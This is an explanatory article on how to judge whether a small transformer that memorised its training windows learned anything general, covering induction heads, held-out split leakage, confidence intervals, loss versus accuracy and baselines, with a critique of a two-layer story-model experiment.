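# How to tell whether a small transformer that memorised its training windows learned anything general

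## What it means for a transformer to memorise its training windows

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, characters or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. If the text is short and training passes over it many times, even a small transformer can learn to give the correct next token the highest probability every time. The model may have memorised the text, which means it predicts correctly by using stored facts about the training data, and this success does not carry over to new data. Or it may contain a generalising mechanism, a computation that gives right answers on inputs absent from training because it follows the rule that produced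 them. Both can give exactly the same output on the training text, so a perfect score there does not show which one the model uses.

### From a text to windows

A training program usually cuts a text into windows, fixed-length runs of consecutive tokens, and trains the model to predict the token after each. Take the eight-token sentence "the dog saw the cat and ran home" and a context of three tokens:

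| Window | Next token |
|---|---|
| the dog saw | the |
| dog saw the | cat |
| saw the cat | and |
| the cat and | ran |
| cat and ran | home |

A text of $n$ tokens gives $n-k$ windows of length $k$ that have a next token, which here is $8-3=5$. Neighbouring windows share $k-1$ tokens, so the same word appears several times in slightly different contexts. For example, "cat" is the next token to predict for one window and part of the input in three more.

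The five windows are all different, so a lookup table with five rows would score 100 per cent on them without encoding anything about how English works. A cruder table that recorded only how often each token follows another would do almost as well. It could not determine which token comes after "the", because "dog" and "cat" each follow it once.

A window yields more than one training example. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual type for language, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The model can therefore predict the next token at every position in the window at once, such as "dog" after "the" and "saw" after "the dog".

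### How a small transformer makes a prediction

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in many small models also includes a vector for the token's position. This starts off what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running sum at each position, which every later component reads from and adds to. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the sum after $L$ layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, is

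$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$ is proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, so the weight is large when the query and key have a large dot product. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream at position $t$. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. The unembedding matrix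 then turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A transformer's components add their outputs together, so one can ask what a model could do with fewer of them. Elhage and colleagues started with a transformer with no layers, then added attention layers one at a time. With no layers, the model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token. Every larger transformer has the same direct path from embedding to output, which helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". One layer of attention adds what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. Bigrams and skip-trigrams both amount to tables of which tokens go together. With two layers of attention,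 they found induction heads, which carry out a procedure that needs no such table.

### Stored answers, shortcuts and generalising mechanisms

Suppose the sentence about the dog opens a longer story that also contains "the old miller woke and the old miller sighed". A model trained on the story with a longer context gets the input "the old miller woke and the old" and correctly predicts "miller". The input has the form A B … A, where A is "old" and B is "miller". At least three different mechanisms inside the model could have produced B.

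One possibility is that the model has stored the answer, because training tied this particular run of tokens to "miller". In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) describe the crudest way to do this, with one neuron for each sequence that fires on that sequence alone. Packing many such detectors into shared neurons would need fewer neurons, and they found something like that in toy networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. After training on few examples, the hidden layer arranged the individual examples as the corners of a regular polygon, but after training on many, it arranged a handful of the underlying features that way instead. They call their theory of memorisation naive, and these networks are not transformers, but the contrast helps show what storing an example could mean.

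A stored answer can depend on any token in the window, relevant or not. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. While the network got only its training strings right, it had large weights spread over all the digits. By the time it classified new strings perfectly, the weights on the other twenty-seven digits had become very small. The word "woke" in the miller's sentence is irrelevant to the answer in the same way as those twenty-seven digits.

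The model may instead use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution, and often on held-out data from it, but fails when the distribution changes. If "miller" follows "old" more often in the story than any other word does, then predicting "miller" after every "old" is such a rule. This could fairly be called memorisation too, since word frequencies are facts about the training text. But the frequency of "miller" after "old" also helps on a page of the same story that the model never saw, where a stored passage is useless, so a shortcut can pass a held-out test that pure storage would fail.

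The last candidate is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule A B … A → B holds whatever A and B are. After "the old kettle fell and the old", such a head raises the probability of "kettle", even if "kettle" never came right after "old" in the training story.

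### The induction head, step by step

The procedure takes two attention heads in different layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "miller" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "miller", and the token before it was "old".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position from the present token, "old". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key that matches "old" therefore sits at the position of "miller", one step after the first "old", and the attention goes there.
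3. The head copies. Its value carries the identity of the token it attends to, and its output raises the logit of that same token, "miller".

Elhage and colleagues report that if the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the sequence and does nothing.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the first step is necessary because B and the second A initially have no information in common, so a single layer has nothing to match on. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, on lists of item-label pairs, and could identify the whole procedure from its weights. In the first layer, for instance, a plot of the attention scores between positions was dark except along the line just off the diagonal, which pairs each position with the one before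 it.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated character sequences with the bigram statistics of a small Shakespeare file, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by an output character newly drawn for that sequence. When the triggers were the same throughout training, a two-layer model predicted the output character with over 99 per cent accuracy from the second occurrence of a trigger onwards. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

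The induction head is the standard example of a circuit, a set of connected model components that interventions show to carry out an identifiable computation together. In an unusually clean test, Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. Neither a stored passage nor the frequency of one token after another could help, because the sequence had never occurred before and its tokens had no usual successors. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behaviour on such sequences, partly to exclude similar-looking heads that attend to whatever earlier token would plausibly come next.

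Trained heads don't always follow the three steps exactly. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, an induction head trained with fixed triggers became active only for those triggers, while one trained with triggers that varied between sequences was active for every repeated token. So a head can copy any B and still work only for a memorised list of As. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied sequences in which the next token depends on several earlier ones. They found that the circuit combines exact and partial matches of the context, with weights that grow exponentially with the overlap. Both findings are reasons to check which inputs an induction head works on.

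### Why the answer is seldom one or the other

Researchers often use three techniques to search for such circuits. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from the model's activations, the vectors its components produce on a given input. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's predictions change. Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the answer changes to that of the first run. Barez and colleagues treat a probe's result as evidence of what can be decoded from the activations, and count it as mechanistic evidence only if an intervention supports it.

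A transformer can store some answers and still generalise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had random wrong answers. No rule of arithmetic produces those answers, so a model that reproduces them must have stored them. By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the training answers, both correct and wrong, and answered nearly all new sums correctly.

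On the corrupted sums, the model still worked out part of the correct answer before overwriting it with the stored one. Du and colleagues found this by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, which works like a probe that needs no training. At layer 2 they could read the true first digit about half the time, and the false one about 10 per cent of the time. By the last layer the figures were close to 0 and 100 per cent.

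In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", Du and colleagues removed the signal for the mentor from the activations. The model also got worse at reproducing the wrong answers it had stored, although in principle it could have stored them without identifying the mentor. The models were small and their training data had little noise, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse as the noise grows. Even so, the results show that finding stored answers in a model does not count as evidence against a general mechanism.

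A shortcut and an induction head can also coexist, because both add to the same logits. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) derives this for an idealised two-layer transformer. In that model, a candidate token's logit is a term from attention to the context plus, if the model has stored statistics for that token pair, the logarithm of the pair's bigram probability in the training data. Both terms may therefore contribute to a correct prediction.

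Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) measure memorisation and generalisation separately in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their mathematical model, a fraction of the training labels is random and the rest follow a rule, much as English speakers form "jumped" by rule but have to memorise "went". Memorisation error is the share of random labels that the trained network gets wrong. Generalisation error is its error rate on new inputs labelled by the rule, and the same network can have low error on both measures.

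Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced memorising to identifiable components of its own, so it is not simply what remains when no circuit is present.

### What a test has to separate

The story about the miller shows which inputs are worth trying. The table gives the token that each explanation, acting alone, would favour.

| Input | Stored answer | Frequency shortcut | Induction head |
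|---|---|---|---|
| the old miller woke and the old | miller | miller | miller |
| the dog saw the | cat | commonest token after "the" | dog |
| a cow passed the old | nothing definite | miller | nothing to copy |
| the old kettle fell and the old | nothing definite | miller | kettle |

The first input is useless as a test, even if the model always gets it right. The second comes from the training text, but an induction head pushes towards the wrong word there, so a model with perfect training accuracy must contain something that outweighs the head. On the last input, "kettle" would be strong evidence for induction, since nothing else in the table favours it. "Miller" would be harder to interpret. It fits the shortcut, but it might also be a stored answer that the model still gives when a few tokens change. Du and colleagues did find that their model spread its stored answers over many parts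 of the input instead of tying them to one exact key.

Gibson and colleagues carried out this kind of comparison in full. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model could identify which training chain a sequence came from and apply that chain's stored probabilities, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four strategies. For each strategy, the researchers wrote down the ideal predictor and measured how far the model's output was from it, on both training chains and new ones. Still, models trained on many chains sometimes came out close to both a memorising predictor and a generalising one, because both predict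 something near a uniform spread over the states. A good match with one explanation is weak evidence when the others match as well, so it helps to ask of each test which of the three explanations would have predicted a different result.

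## A two-layer model trained on one short story

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a single-author research page published in 2026 without peer review, describes a small transformer that got all its training windows right and almost everything wrong on the rest of the same story. The author was mainly interested in retrieval, where a model has to look up the answer earlier in its input, and trained the story model as a side experiment to show what the measurements look like when a model mostly memorises. The experiment is close to the case of the miller's story, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

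### The story and how the author probably split it

The story is 1,168 tokens long. The model had a context of 24 tokens, two layers with two attention heads each, and a width of 32, so the residual stream held 32 numbers at each position. The author trained it for 150 epochs (passes over the training data) in batches of 32 windows, or about 4,350 weight updates.

There were 910 training cases, 117 validation cases and 117 test cases. Researchers usually compare versions of a model on validation data and keep the test data for a final score. Another 117 cases made up a length test, with 40 tokens of context instead of the 24 used in training.

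The author lists these sizes without describing the split, but the model probably trained on the first four-fifths of the story, with the next tenth used for validation and the last tenth for testing. The first three sizes add up to 1,144, which is 1,168 − 24, the number of 24-token windows in the story that have a next token. Cutting the story at 80 and 90 per cent of its length gives blocks of 934, 117 and 117 tokens. The first 24 tokens have no full window before them, which leaves 934 − 24 = 910 tokens to predict in the first block.

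Shuffling the windows and setting aside two random tenths would have put 114 cases in each held-out set. It would probably also have raised the scores through leakage, because most held-out answers would also have appeared in neighbouring training windows.

The longer-context set also has 117 cases, and the model's accuracy on it equals the test accuracy at both reported checkpoints. The targets are probably the same last 117 tokens of the story, with 16 more tokens of context before each. If so, the longer-context set gives no independent evidence about how well the model predicts new text.

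### The scores as counts

Training accuracy rose to 1.0. The author gives held-out accuracy after the first epoch, when it was at its best, and at the end. With 117 cases in a set, each correct answer adds 0.85 percentage points, so the reported rates represent small numbers of correct answers. A test accuracy of 0.0769, for instance, means 9 out of 117.

| Held-out set | Correct after epoch 1 | 95% interval | Correct at the end | 95% interval |
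|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 11 of 117 (9.4%) | 5–16% | 5 of 117 (4.3%) | 2–10% |
| Test | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 4–14% | 3 of 117 (2.6%) | 1–7% |
| Longer context | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 4–14% | 3 of 117 (2.6%) | 1–7% |

These are Wilson intervals, which give the range of underlying accuracies that fit a count reasonably well if the cases are independent. For a proportion $\hat p$ out of $n$ cases, the limits are

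$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when the count is this small. For 3 out of 117 it gives a range from −0.3 to 5.4 per cent, and an accuracy cannot be negative. Wilson's formula gives 0.9 to 7.3 per cent.

The highest upper limit in the table is 16 per cent, far below the training accuracy of 100 per cent. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 tokens, so the cases aren't independent and contain less information than the formula assumes. But even if all 117 were equivalent to only ten independent cases, and the model got all ten wrong, the upper limit would be 28 per cent. Sampling error therefore can't explain the held-out gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on data kept out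 of training.

The author also writes that held-out accuracy "collapses" during training, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The number of correct answers on the test set fell from 9 to 3 out of 117. Both checkpoints were tested on the same cases, so the comparison depends on those where the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the two checkpoints were equally accurate, each such change would be equally likely to go in either direction.

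The author gives only totals, so we don't know how many answers switched between right and wrong. If the final three correct answers were all among the original nine, the model lost six and gained none. A result at least that lopsided, in either direction, has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3 per cent. If none of the three was among the nine, the model lost nine and gained three, and the probability is about 15 per cent.

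Validation accuracy also fell, from 11 correct answers to 5. Pooling the two sets gives a fall from 20 to 8 correct answers out of 234, and the same calculation then gives at most 4 per cent. That would be fairly good evidence if the cases were independent, but the author also chose epoch 1 because it had the best held-out score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

The other reason is that correct answers may not be independent of each other. After one pass over the data, the model may have been predicting one or two common tokens almost everywhere. All nine correct test answers could then be occurrences of the same token, and a change in how often the model predicts that token would be enough to lose most of them. A fall in held-out accuracy is plausible, but this run is only weak evidence for it.

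### Whether the model had room to store the answers

A rough calculation shows that the model was probably large enough to store all 910 answers. If it had been too small, its perfect training score would itself have been evidence that it had learned a rule.

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of $V$ takes at most $\log_2 V$ bits. The story has 1,168 tokens, so it has at most 1,168 distinct ones, and $\log_2 1168$ is about 10.2. The 910 training answers therefore take at most about 9,300 bits. The true figure must be lower, because words repeat and some are much more common than others.

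If the story model uses the architecture described for the experiments that follow models through training, each layer has four 32 × 32 attention matrices (4,096 parameters) and three 32 × 64 MLP matrices (6,144 parameters). The two-layer model then has about 20,500 parameters, excluding embeddings.

Morris, Sitawarin et al. (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store by training models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. They calculated how many bits a trained model saved when encoding its training data, and enlarged the dataset until the saving stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 20,500 parameters could hold about 74,000 bits, roughly eight times what the story needs.

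Applying this figure to the story model is an extrapolation. The smallest model Morris and colleagues measured had about 80,400 parameters. That total evidently includes embeddings, because a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens at a width of 32 accounts for 65,536 of them. Morris and colleagues also trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, far longer than the story run.

A more cautious estimate comes from models of about the right size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, including embeddings, to memorise random answers to random four-token inputs. The maximum these models stored fits a straight line of 0.785 bits per parameter plus 625 bits. For 20,500 parameters, that gives about 16,700 bits, less than a quarter of the other estimate but still well above 9,300 bits.

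Song and Ye's figure may also be too low for the story model. They trained with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both tend to make storage harder. Song and Ye describe their maxima as amounts their models achieved, not as upper limits for the architecture.

A model with enough capacity to memorise its training answers hasn't necessarily memorised them. Song and Ye also trained transformers on division modulo a prime number. Some of the smaller models had more than enough capacity to memorise their training answers, yet they generalised to new divisions without memorising first. Song and Ye link this to speed, since those models learned the division faster than they could fit an equal amount of random data. The story model's estimated capacity means that memorisation could explain its training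 score, but the evidence that it did memorise comes from the held-out scores.

### Why the length test is uninformative here

A predictor that ignores its input could have matched the story model on held-out text. In English prose, "the" makes up very roughly 5 to 7 per cent of words. If the story's tokens are words, always answering "the" would get about six to eight of the 117 test answers right. The model got 9 right after the first epoch and 3 at the end.

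The score of such a trivial predictor is a baseline. The author doesn't report it for this story, although computing it would only require finding the most common token in the training text and counting how often it appears in the test text. Without that count, the exact baseline is unknown, but the model clearly scored close to it or below it.

A model can fall below the floor by becoming more specific to its training text. Early in training, it has mostly learned which tokens are common, so it predicts those, and on new text they are sometimes right. Later, it has learned how particular passages continue. Given an unfamiliar passage, it may predict a word such as "kettle" with high confidence where "the" was more likely to be right. This would explain a fall from 9 to 3 without any loss of general ability, which the model may never have had.

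A length test is also useless when accuracy is at the floor. Giving a model 40 tokens instead of 24 tests whether a mechanism that works at the usual length still works on longer inputs, so a failure is visible only if the model scores well at the usual length. The story model scored 7.7 per cent at both lengths after epoch 1 and 2.6 per cent at both lengths at the end. Someone who looked only at the difference between lengths would see no drop and might wrongly conclude that the model handles longer inputs perfectly.

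Accuracy over all tokens is also a flawed measure because many tokens in a story are unpredictable, however good the model is. After "the old miller woke and", the next word could be "sighed", "yawned" or hundreds of others. A low score on unseen prose is therefore partly due to this unpredictability, and even a working induction head might raise it only a little.

The same author ran into this problem in a later project, described in the unfinished draft *From Retrieval Motifs To SGD Circuit Selection* (Alex, 2026). In that project, a model reads a stream of symbols that assigns values to keys and later queries those keys. Alex calls overall token accuracy misleading for this task because many of the tokens are random by design. Only about 12.75 per cent of the next tokens are answers that the model can look up, so Alex uses accuracy on those answers as a main score.

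A similar test would work for the story. In some held-out windows, the last token also appears earlier in the window, followed by the token the model should predict next. An induction head would get these right, and a model that only stored training passages usually wouldn't. Accuracy on these windows would be better evidence of general learning than accuracy on all 117, although a passage this short might contain only a few of them.

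### A task on which a length test works

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* also includes a symbolic key-value task, where the answer is always somewhere in the prompt. A typical prompt, leaving out a start marker, is

`K3 V4 ; K1 V7 ; K5 V0 ; Q K5 →`

and the correct answer is V0, the value paired with key K5. There are eight keys and eight values. Each training prompt has three pairs in random order, and the author used 5,000 prompts for training and 500 each for validation and testing. For the length test, another 500 prompts had four pairs. The model again had two layers with two heads each, but its width was 48.

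Memorising the training prompts would help little on this task. If no key or value repeats within a prompt, there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to choose the three keys in order and 336 ways to choose the values. With three possible queries, that makes 338,688 prompts, and the training set contains about 1.5 per cent of them. Even if the author did not remove duplicates, only about seven of the 500 test prompts would probably have appeared in training.

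The model correctly answered 99.8 per cent of the training prompts, 95.6 per cent of the test prompts (478 of 500, Wilson interval about 93 to 97 per cent) and 72.8 per cent of the prompts with four pairs (364 of 500, Wilson interval about 69 to 77 per cent). With this many prompts, the drop from 95.6 to 72.8 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop is also easy to interpret, because the score started high and stayed well above chance. Picking a value at random from a four-pair prompt would be right a quarter of the time, or about a third of the time if values can repeat within a prompt. The model scored 72.8 per cent on prompts longer than any it had trained on, so it had learned something that partly carries over to an extra pair.

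Total accuracy can't show why the model failed on the other prompts. A model that looked up the answer as reliably as before when the right pair was in any of three places, but always failed when it was in the fourth, would score three-quarters of 95.6 per cent, or 71.7 per cent, well inside the interval. A model that got somewhat worse at every place could reach the same total. Measuring accuracy separately for each place would distinguish the two cases.

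The author traces the answers to a first-layer component that supports a lookup in the second layer, which then writes the chosen value. The layers divide the work roughly as they do in an induction head, except that this model has to answer after the arrow rather than straight after the key.

This is good evidence of lookup within one rigid template, but it doesn't show much more than that. In the later draft, Alex reports rejecting an earlier key-value format as too artificial. That format also had a single answer at the end, and one reason for rejecting it was that a model might learn the format instead of the relation between keys and values. The four-pair test only partly addresses this risk, because it changes the number of pairs but nothing else about the format.

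### Whether the story is a matched negative control

The author presents the story as a "matched negative control" for the retrieval experiments. A negative control is a case where the effect under study should be absent, so running the same measurements on it shows whether they give a positive result anyway. In a matched control, everything else stays as similar as possible, so that only the factor of interest can explain a difference in the results.

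The story run is not matched in that sense to the six textual retrieval runs that are the author's main subject. It has the same number of layers, heads and epochs, but the retrieval models were twice as wide, had a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and trained on at least 30,000 prompts instead of 910 windows. They also received at least 70,000 weight updates, about sixteen times as many as the story model. The story model's higher learning rate or shorter training could by itself have kept a circuit from forming, whatever the text.

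The measurements are a bigger problem than the settings. At each checkpoint, the author scored the model's behaviour and several internal signs of retrieval, and noted when each score first crossed a threshold. The scores included routing (whether a head attends to the place that holds the answer), copying (whether a head passes on the token it attends to) and faithfulness (how well a proposed circuit or variable accounts for the model's behaviour under intervention). On the story, the author found no convincing crossing for any of these.

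The behavioural result was inevitable if the author used the same threshold as in the retrieval runs, a validation accuracy of 0.9. That threshold is sensible for prompts that contain their own answers, but no model, however large, could be expected to predict nine out of ten words in unfamiliar fiction, so even a story model with a perfect induction head would have missed it.

Routing and copying scores are hard to interpret on a story. In the prompt about K5, a head that does the lookup should attend to the pair K5 V0, so its attention can be scored against that position. In "the dog saw the cat and ran home", nothing earlier in the sentence supplies "home", so there is no correct position for scoring a head that predicts it.

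One could score routing only in windows where the current token appeared earlier, followed by the correct next token. The author doesn't explain how the scores treat the other windows. A low routing score on the story might therefore mean either that no head does lookup or that too few windows contained such a repeat to measure it.

The author reports some weak local structure in the story model, meaning a suggestive internal sign, such as one head's attention pattern, that nobody has yet shown to be part of a working circuit. The author plots these measurements over training and rightly infers no mechanism from them. It would be equally premature to conclude that the model has no general mechanism. It might have a weak lookup mechanism that stored passages override on ordinary text, much as the correct answers were overridden on Du and colleagues' corrupted sums.

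A direct way to look for an induction head would be to run Elhage and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens, drawing the tokens from the story's vocabulary and fitting both the sequence and its repeat into the 24-token context. Routing and copying scores would then have a definite meaning.

The story run does support the more modest claim that perfect training accuracy alone was not enough for the author's measurements to produce a tidy account of a circuit. This check is useful for any set of measurements with this many scores, because some are likely to look interesting by chance.

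A closer control would keep the retrieval prompts and the model but replace each training answer with a random value fixed for each prompt. Looking up the key would then not help, so the model could reach a high training score only by storing answers. Song and Ye used a control of this kind to time memorisation, with the same architecture and training procedure as their division experiments and random data containing as many bits as the division data.

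Their random data had random inputs as well as random answers, and they caution that two datasets with the same number of bits may not be equally hard to fit. Changing only the answers to the retrieval prompts would keep the inputs the same. It would also keep the routing score meaningful, because every prompt would still contain the pair that a lookup head should attend to.

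## Training accuracy against held-out accuracy

The gap between training and held-out accuracy is only as reliable as the split between the two sets. If windows overlap, tokens from the held-out set can easily end up in the training set by accident, and a model that has memorised all its training windows can then show a gap close to zero.

### How a random split leaks the answers

The usual mistake is to cut the text into windows first and then hold out a random fifth of them. Suppose a window starts at every token (a stride of 1), the context is 24 tokens, and the model is trained on its predictions at every position. Every token away from the ends of the text is then a target in 24 windows. The model predicts it from 24 tokens of context in one window, 23 in the next, and so on down to one.

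The sentence about the dog shows the effect with a context of three. If we hold out the window "dog saw the", which is followed by "cat", two training windows still contain the answer. The model learns to predict "cat" after "saw the" from the window "saw the cat", and after "the" from "the cat and".

With a context of 24, the final target of a held-out window is also a target in 23 other windows. If 80 per cent of the windows go into training at random, the probability that none of those 23 does is about

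$$0.2^{23} \approx 8 \times 10^{-17}$$

So the model has almost always trained on the held-out answer, in 80 per cent of cases with a context only one token shorter. A model that only memorised the text could get nearly all the held-out windows right.

If the model trains only on the last position of each window, each token is a target only once, so this leak mostly disappears. Held-out tokens still appear as inputs in training windows, though. Anyone reporting a random split should therefore state which positions the model trained on.

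The same problem is well known in work on sensor recordings. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the overlap between neighbouring windows of length $L$ and stride $s$ as $(L-s)/L$, which is 23/24, or 96 per cent, in the example above. Under a random split, raising the stride from 2 to 100 samples lowered the classifiers' precision by a median of 0.256, on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of that loss comes from having fewer training windows. The paper recommends reporting the overlap beside every random-split score and treating the score as an upper bound.

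### Splits that keep the answers out

It is safer to divide the text into contiguous blocks before cutting windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this with recordings of machines that run until they fail, and assigns whole blocks to training, validation or testing.

Blocks can still leak at their edges. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), which deals with image data, points out that samples on either side of a boundary are still neighbours, and that the standard remedy is to discard a buffer between them. In text, the leak comes from held-out windows that overlap the training block. If 117 held-out windows come directly after the training text and are scored at all 24 positions, the first has 23 training tokens among its targets, the next has 22, and so on, for a total of 276 of the 2,808 predictions. A model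 that had only stored its training text could therefore score nearly 10 per cent on this "held-out" set.

A buffer of one context length removes the overlap. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of long time series, likewise leaves a gap between the parts of each series. The gap is 168 hours, the longest span that any input or label covers. Its methods also set every scaling constant and threshold using the training part alone. For text, this means building the vocabulary and any word counts from the training text alone.

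A 24-token buffer stops windows from overlapping, but parts of a story are related over much longer distances. The miller and his habits, for example, may turn up in every chapter. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) puts the required gap at about the distance over which the data stay correlated, and no gap inside one short story is that long. A held-out block therefore measures how well the model continues the same story. Testing whether it can predict other stories requires holding out whole documents, and testing whether it has learned a rule such as addition requires holding out cases it could get right only by using the rule.

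Repeated passages need separate treatment, because a refrain can appear in both the training and held-out blocks however carefully the text is cut. One can delete near-duplicates, or keep them and report their scores separately. *Refnd* (2026) reported separate scores for models that predict a property of short protein fragments. Under a random split, 1,494 test fragments had a close relative in the training data and only 231 did not. On those 231, the correlation between predictions and true values fell to 0.448 for a linear model and 0.498 for a small neural network. For text, one could find the longest run of tokens just before each held-out target that also occurs in the training text, and report accuracy by the length of that run.

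### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

Accuracy is how often the model's most probable token is the right one. Training instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token. A wrong answer counts the same for accuracy whether the model gave the wrong token slightly more probability than the right one or nearly all of it, but the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

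Suppose the held-out text continues "old miller yawned", and a model predicts these three tokens at an early and a late checkpoint. Both times it gets the first two right and predicts "sighed" instead of "yawned".

| Right token | $p$, early | $-\ln p$ | $p$, late | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| miller | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| yawned | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
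| **Mean loss** | | **1.07** | | **2.35** |

Accuracy is two out of three at both checkpoints, but the loss more than doubles. The whole increase comes from one wrong answer, "sighed", which the model first favoured slightly and later predicted with near certainty.

Real training runs show the same pattern. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a network's validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, validation accuracy fell only from 74.8 to 73.6 per cent.

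*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger case, in which a language model with a billion parameters was trained for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss rose, yet the gap in loss between wrong and right options on multiple-choice questions kept widening. The model got better at ranking the options while giving all of them less probability. Ni and colleagues suggest overconfidence on certain stretches of text as a plausible cause. A rising held-out loss is therefore good evidence that the model has become overconfident on new text, but weaker evidence that it has lost an ability.

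Recording both measures over the whole run is best, because validation loss can reach its minimum well before training ends. With windows of 64 words, the small models in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) reached their lowest validation loss around epoch 2 of 8. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the minimum came at epoch 16 of 100. Stopping at the first rise is risky, because the loss can go up briefly and then fall further. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) simulated that policy on 174 runs and found that it missed the true minimum in 79 of them, by as much as 0.65 nats. Waiting for five evaluations without improvement missed it in two.

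Overlap between training and test data can completely hide a rise in test loss. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) describes networks trained on 56 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. During training, test loss rose most clearly for the languages where more of the test strings were new.

### Baselines that give a score meaning

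The weakest baseline always guesses the most frequent training token. A bigram predictor, which uses only the current token, is stronger. Longer n-gram predictors use the last two or more tokens. All of these baselines take their counts from the training text alone.

Most long contexts in new text never occurred in training, which is a problem for long n-grams. A back-off predictor drops the oldest tokens until it finds a match. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a version with no limit on length, which always predicts from the longest match in the training data. The paper measures how closely a language model's probabilities follow that predictor's.

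This longest-match predictor is a particularly useful baseline for testing memorisation. With enough context it gets every training window right, and on new text it does about as well as one could expect from stored passages. A transformer that clearly beats it on held-out text must be using more than the longest stored match. It might be using a general mechanism, such as an induction head that copies from the current window, or just a better way of combining stored counts.

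Another easy check is to test an untrained copy of the model. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,168 tokens, it will be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time, with a loss of $\ln 1168$, or about 7.1 nats. A much better score would point to a fault in the evaluation. Running the model is better than relying on the formula, which assumes even probabilities, because a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding tends to start by repeating the current token.

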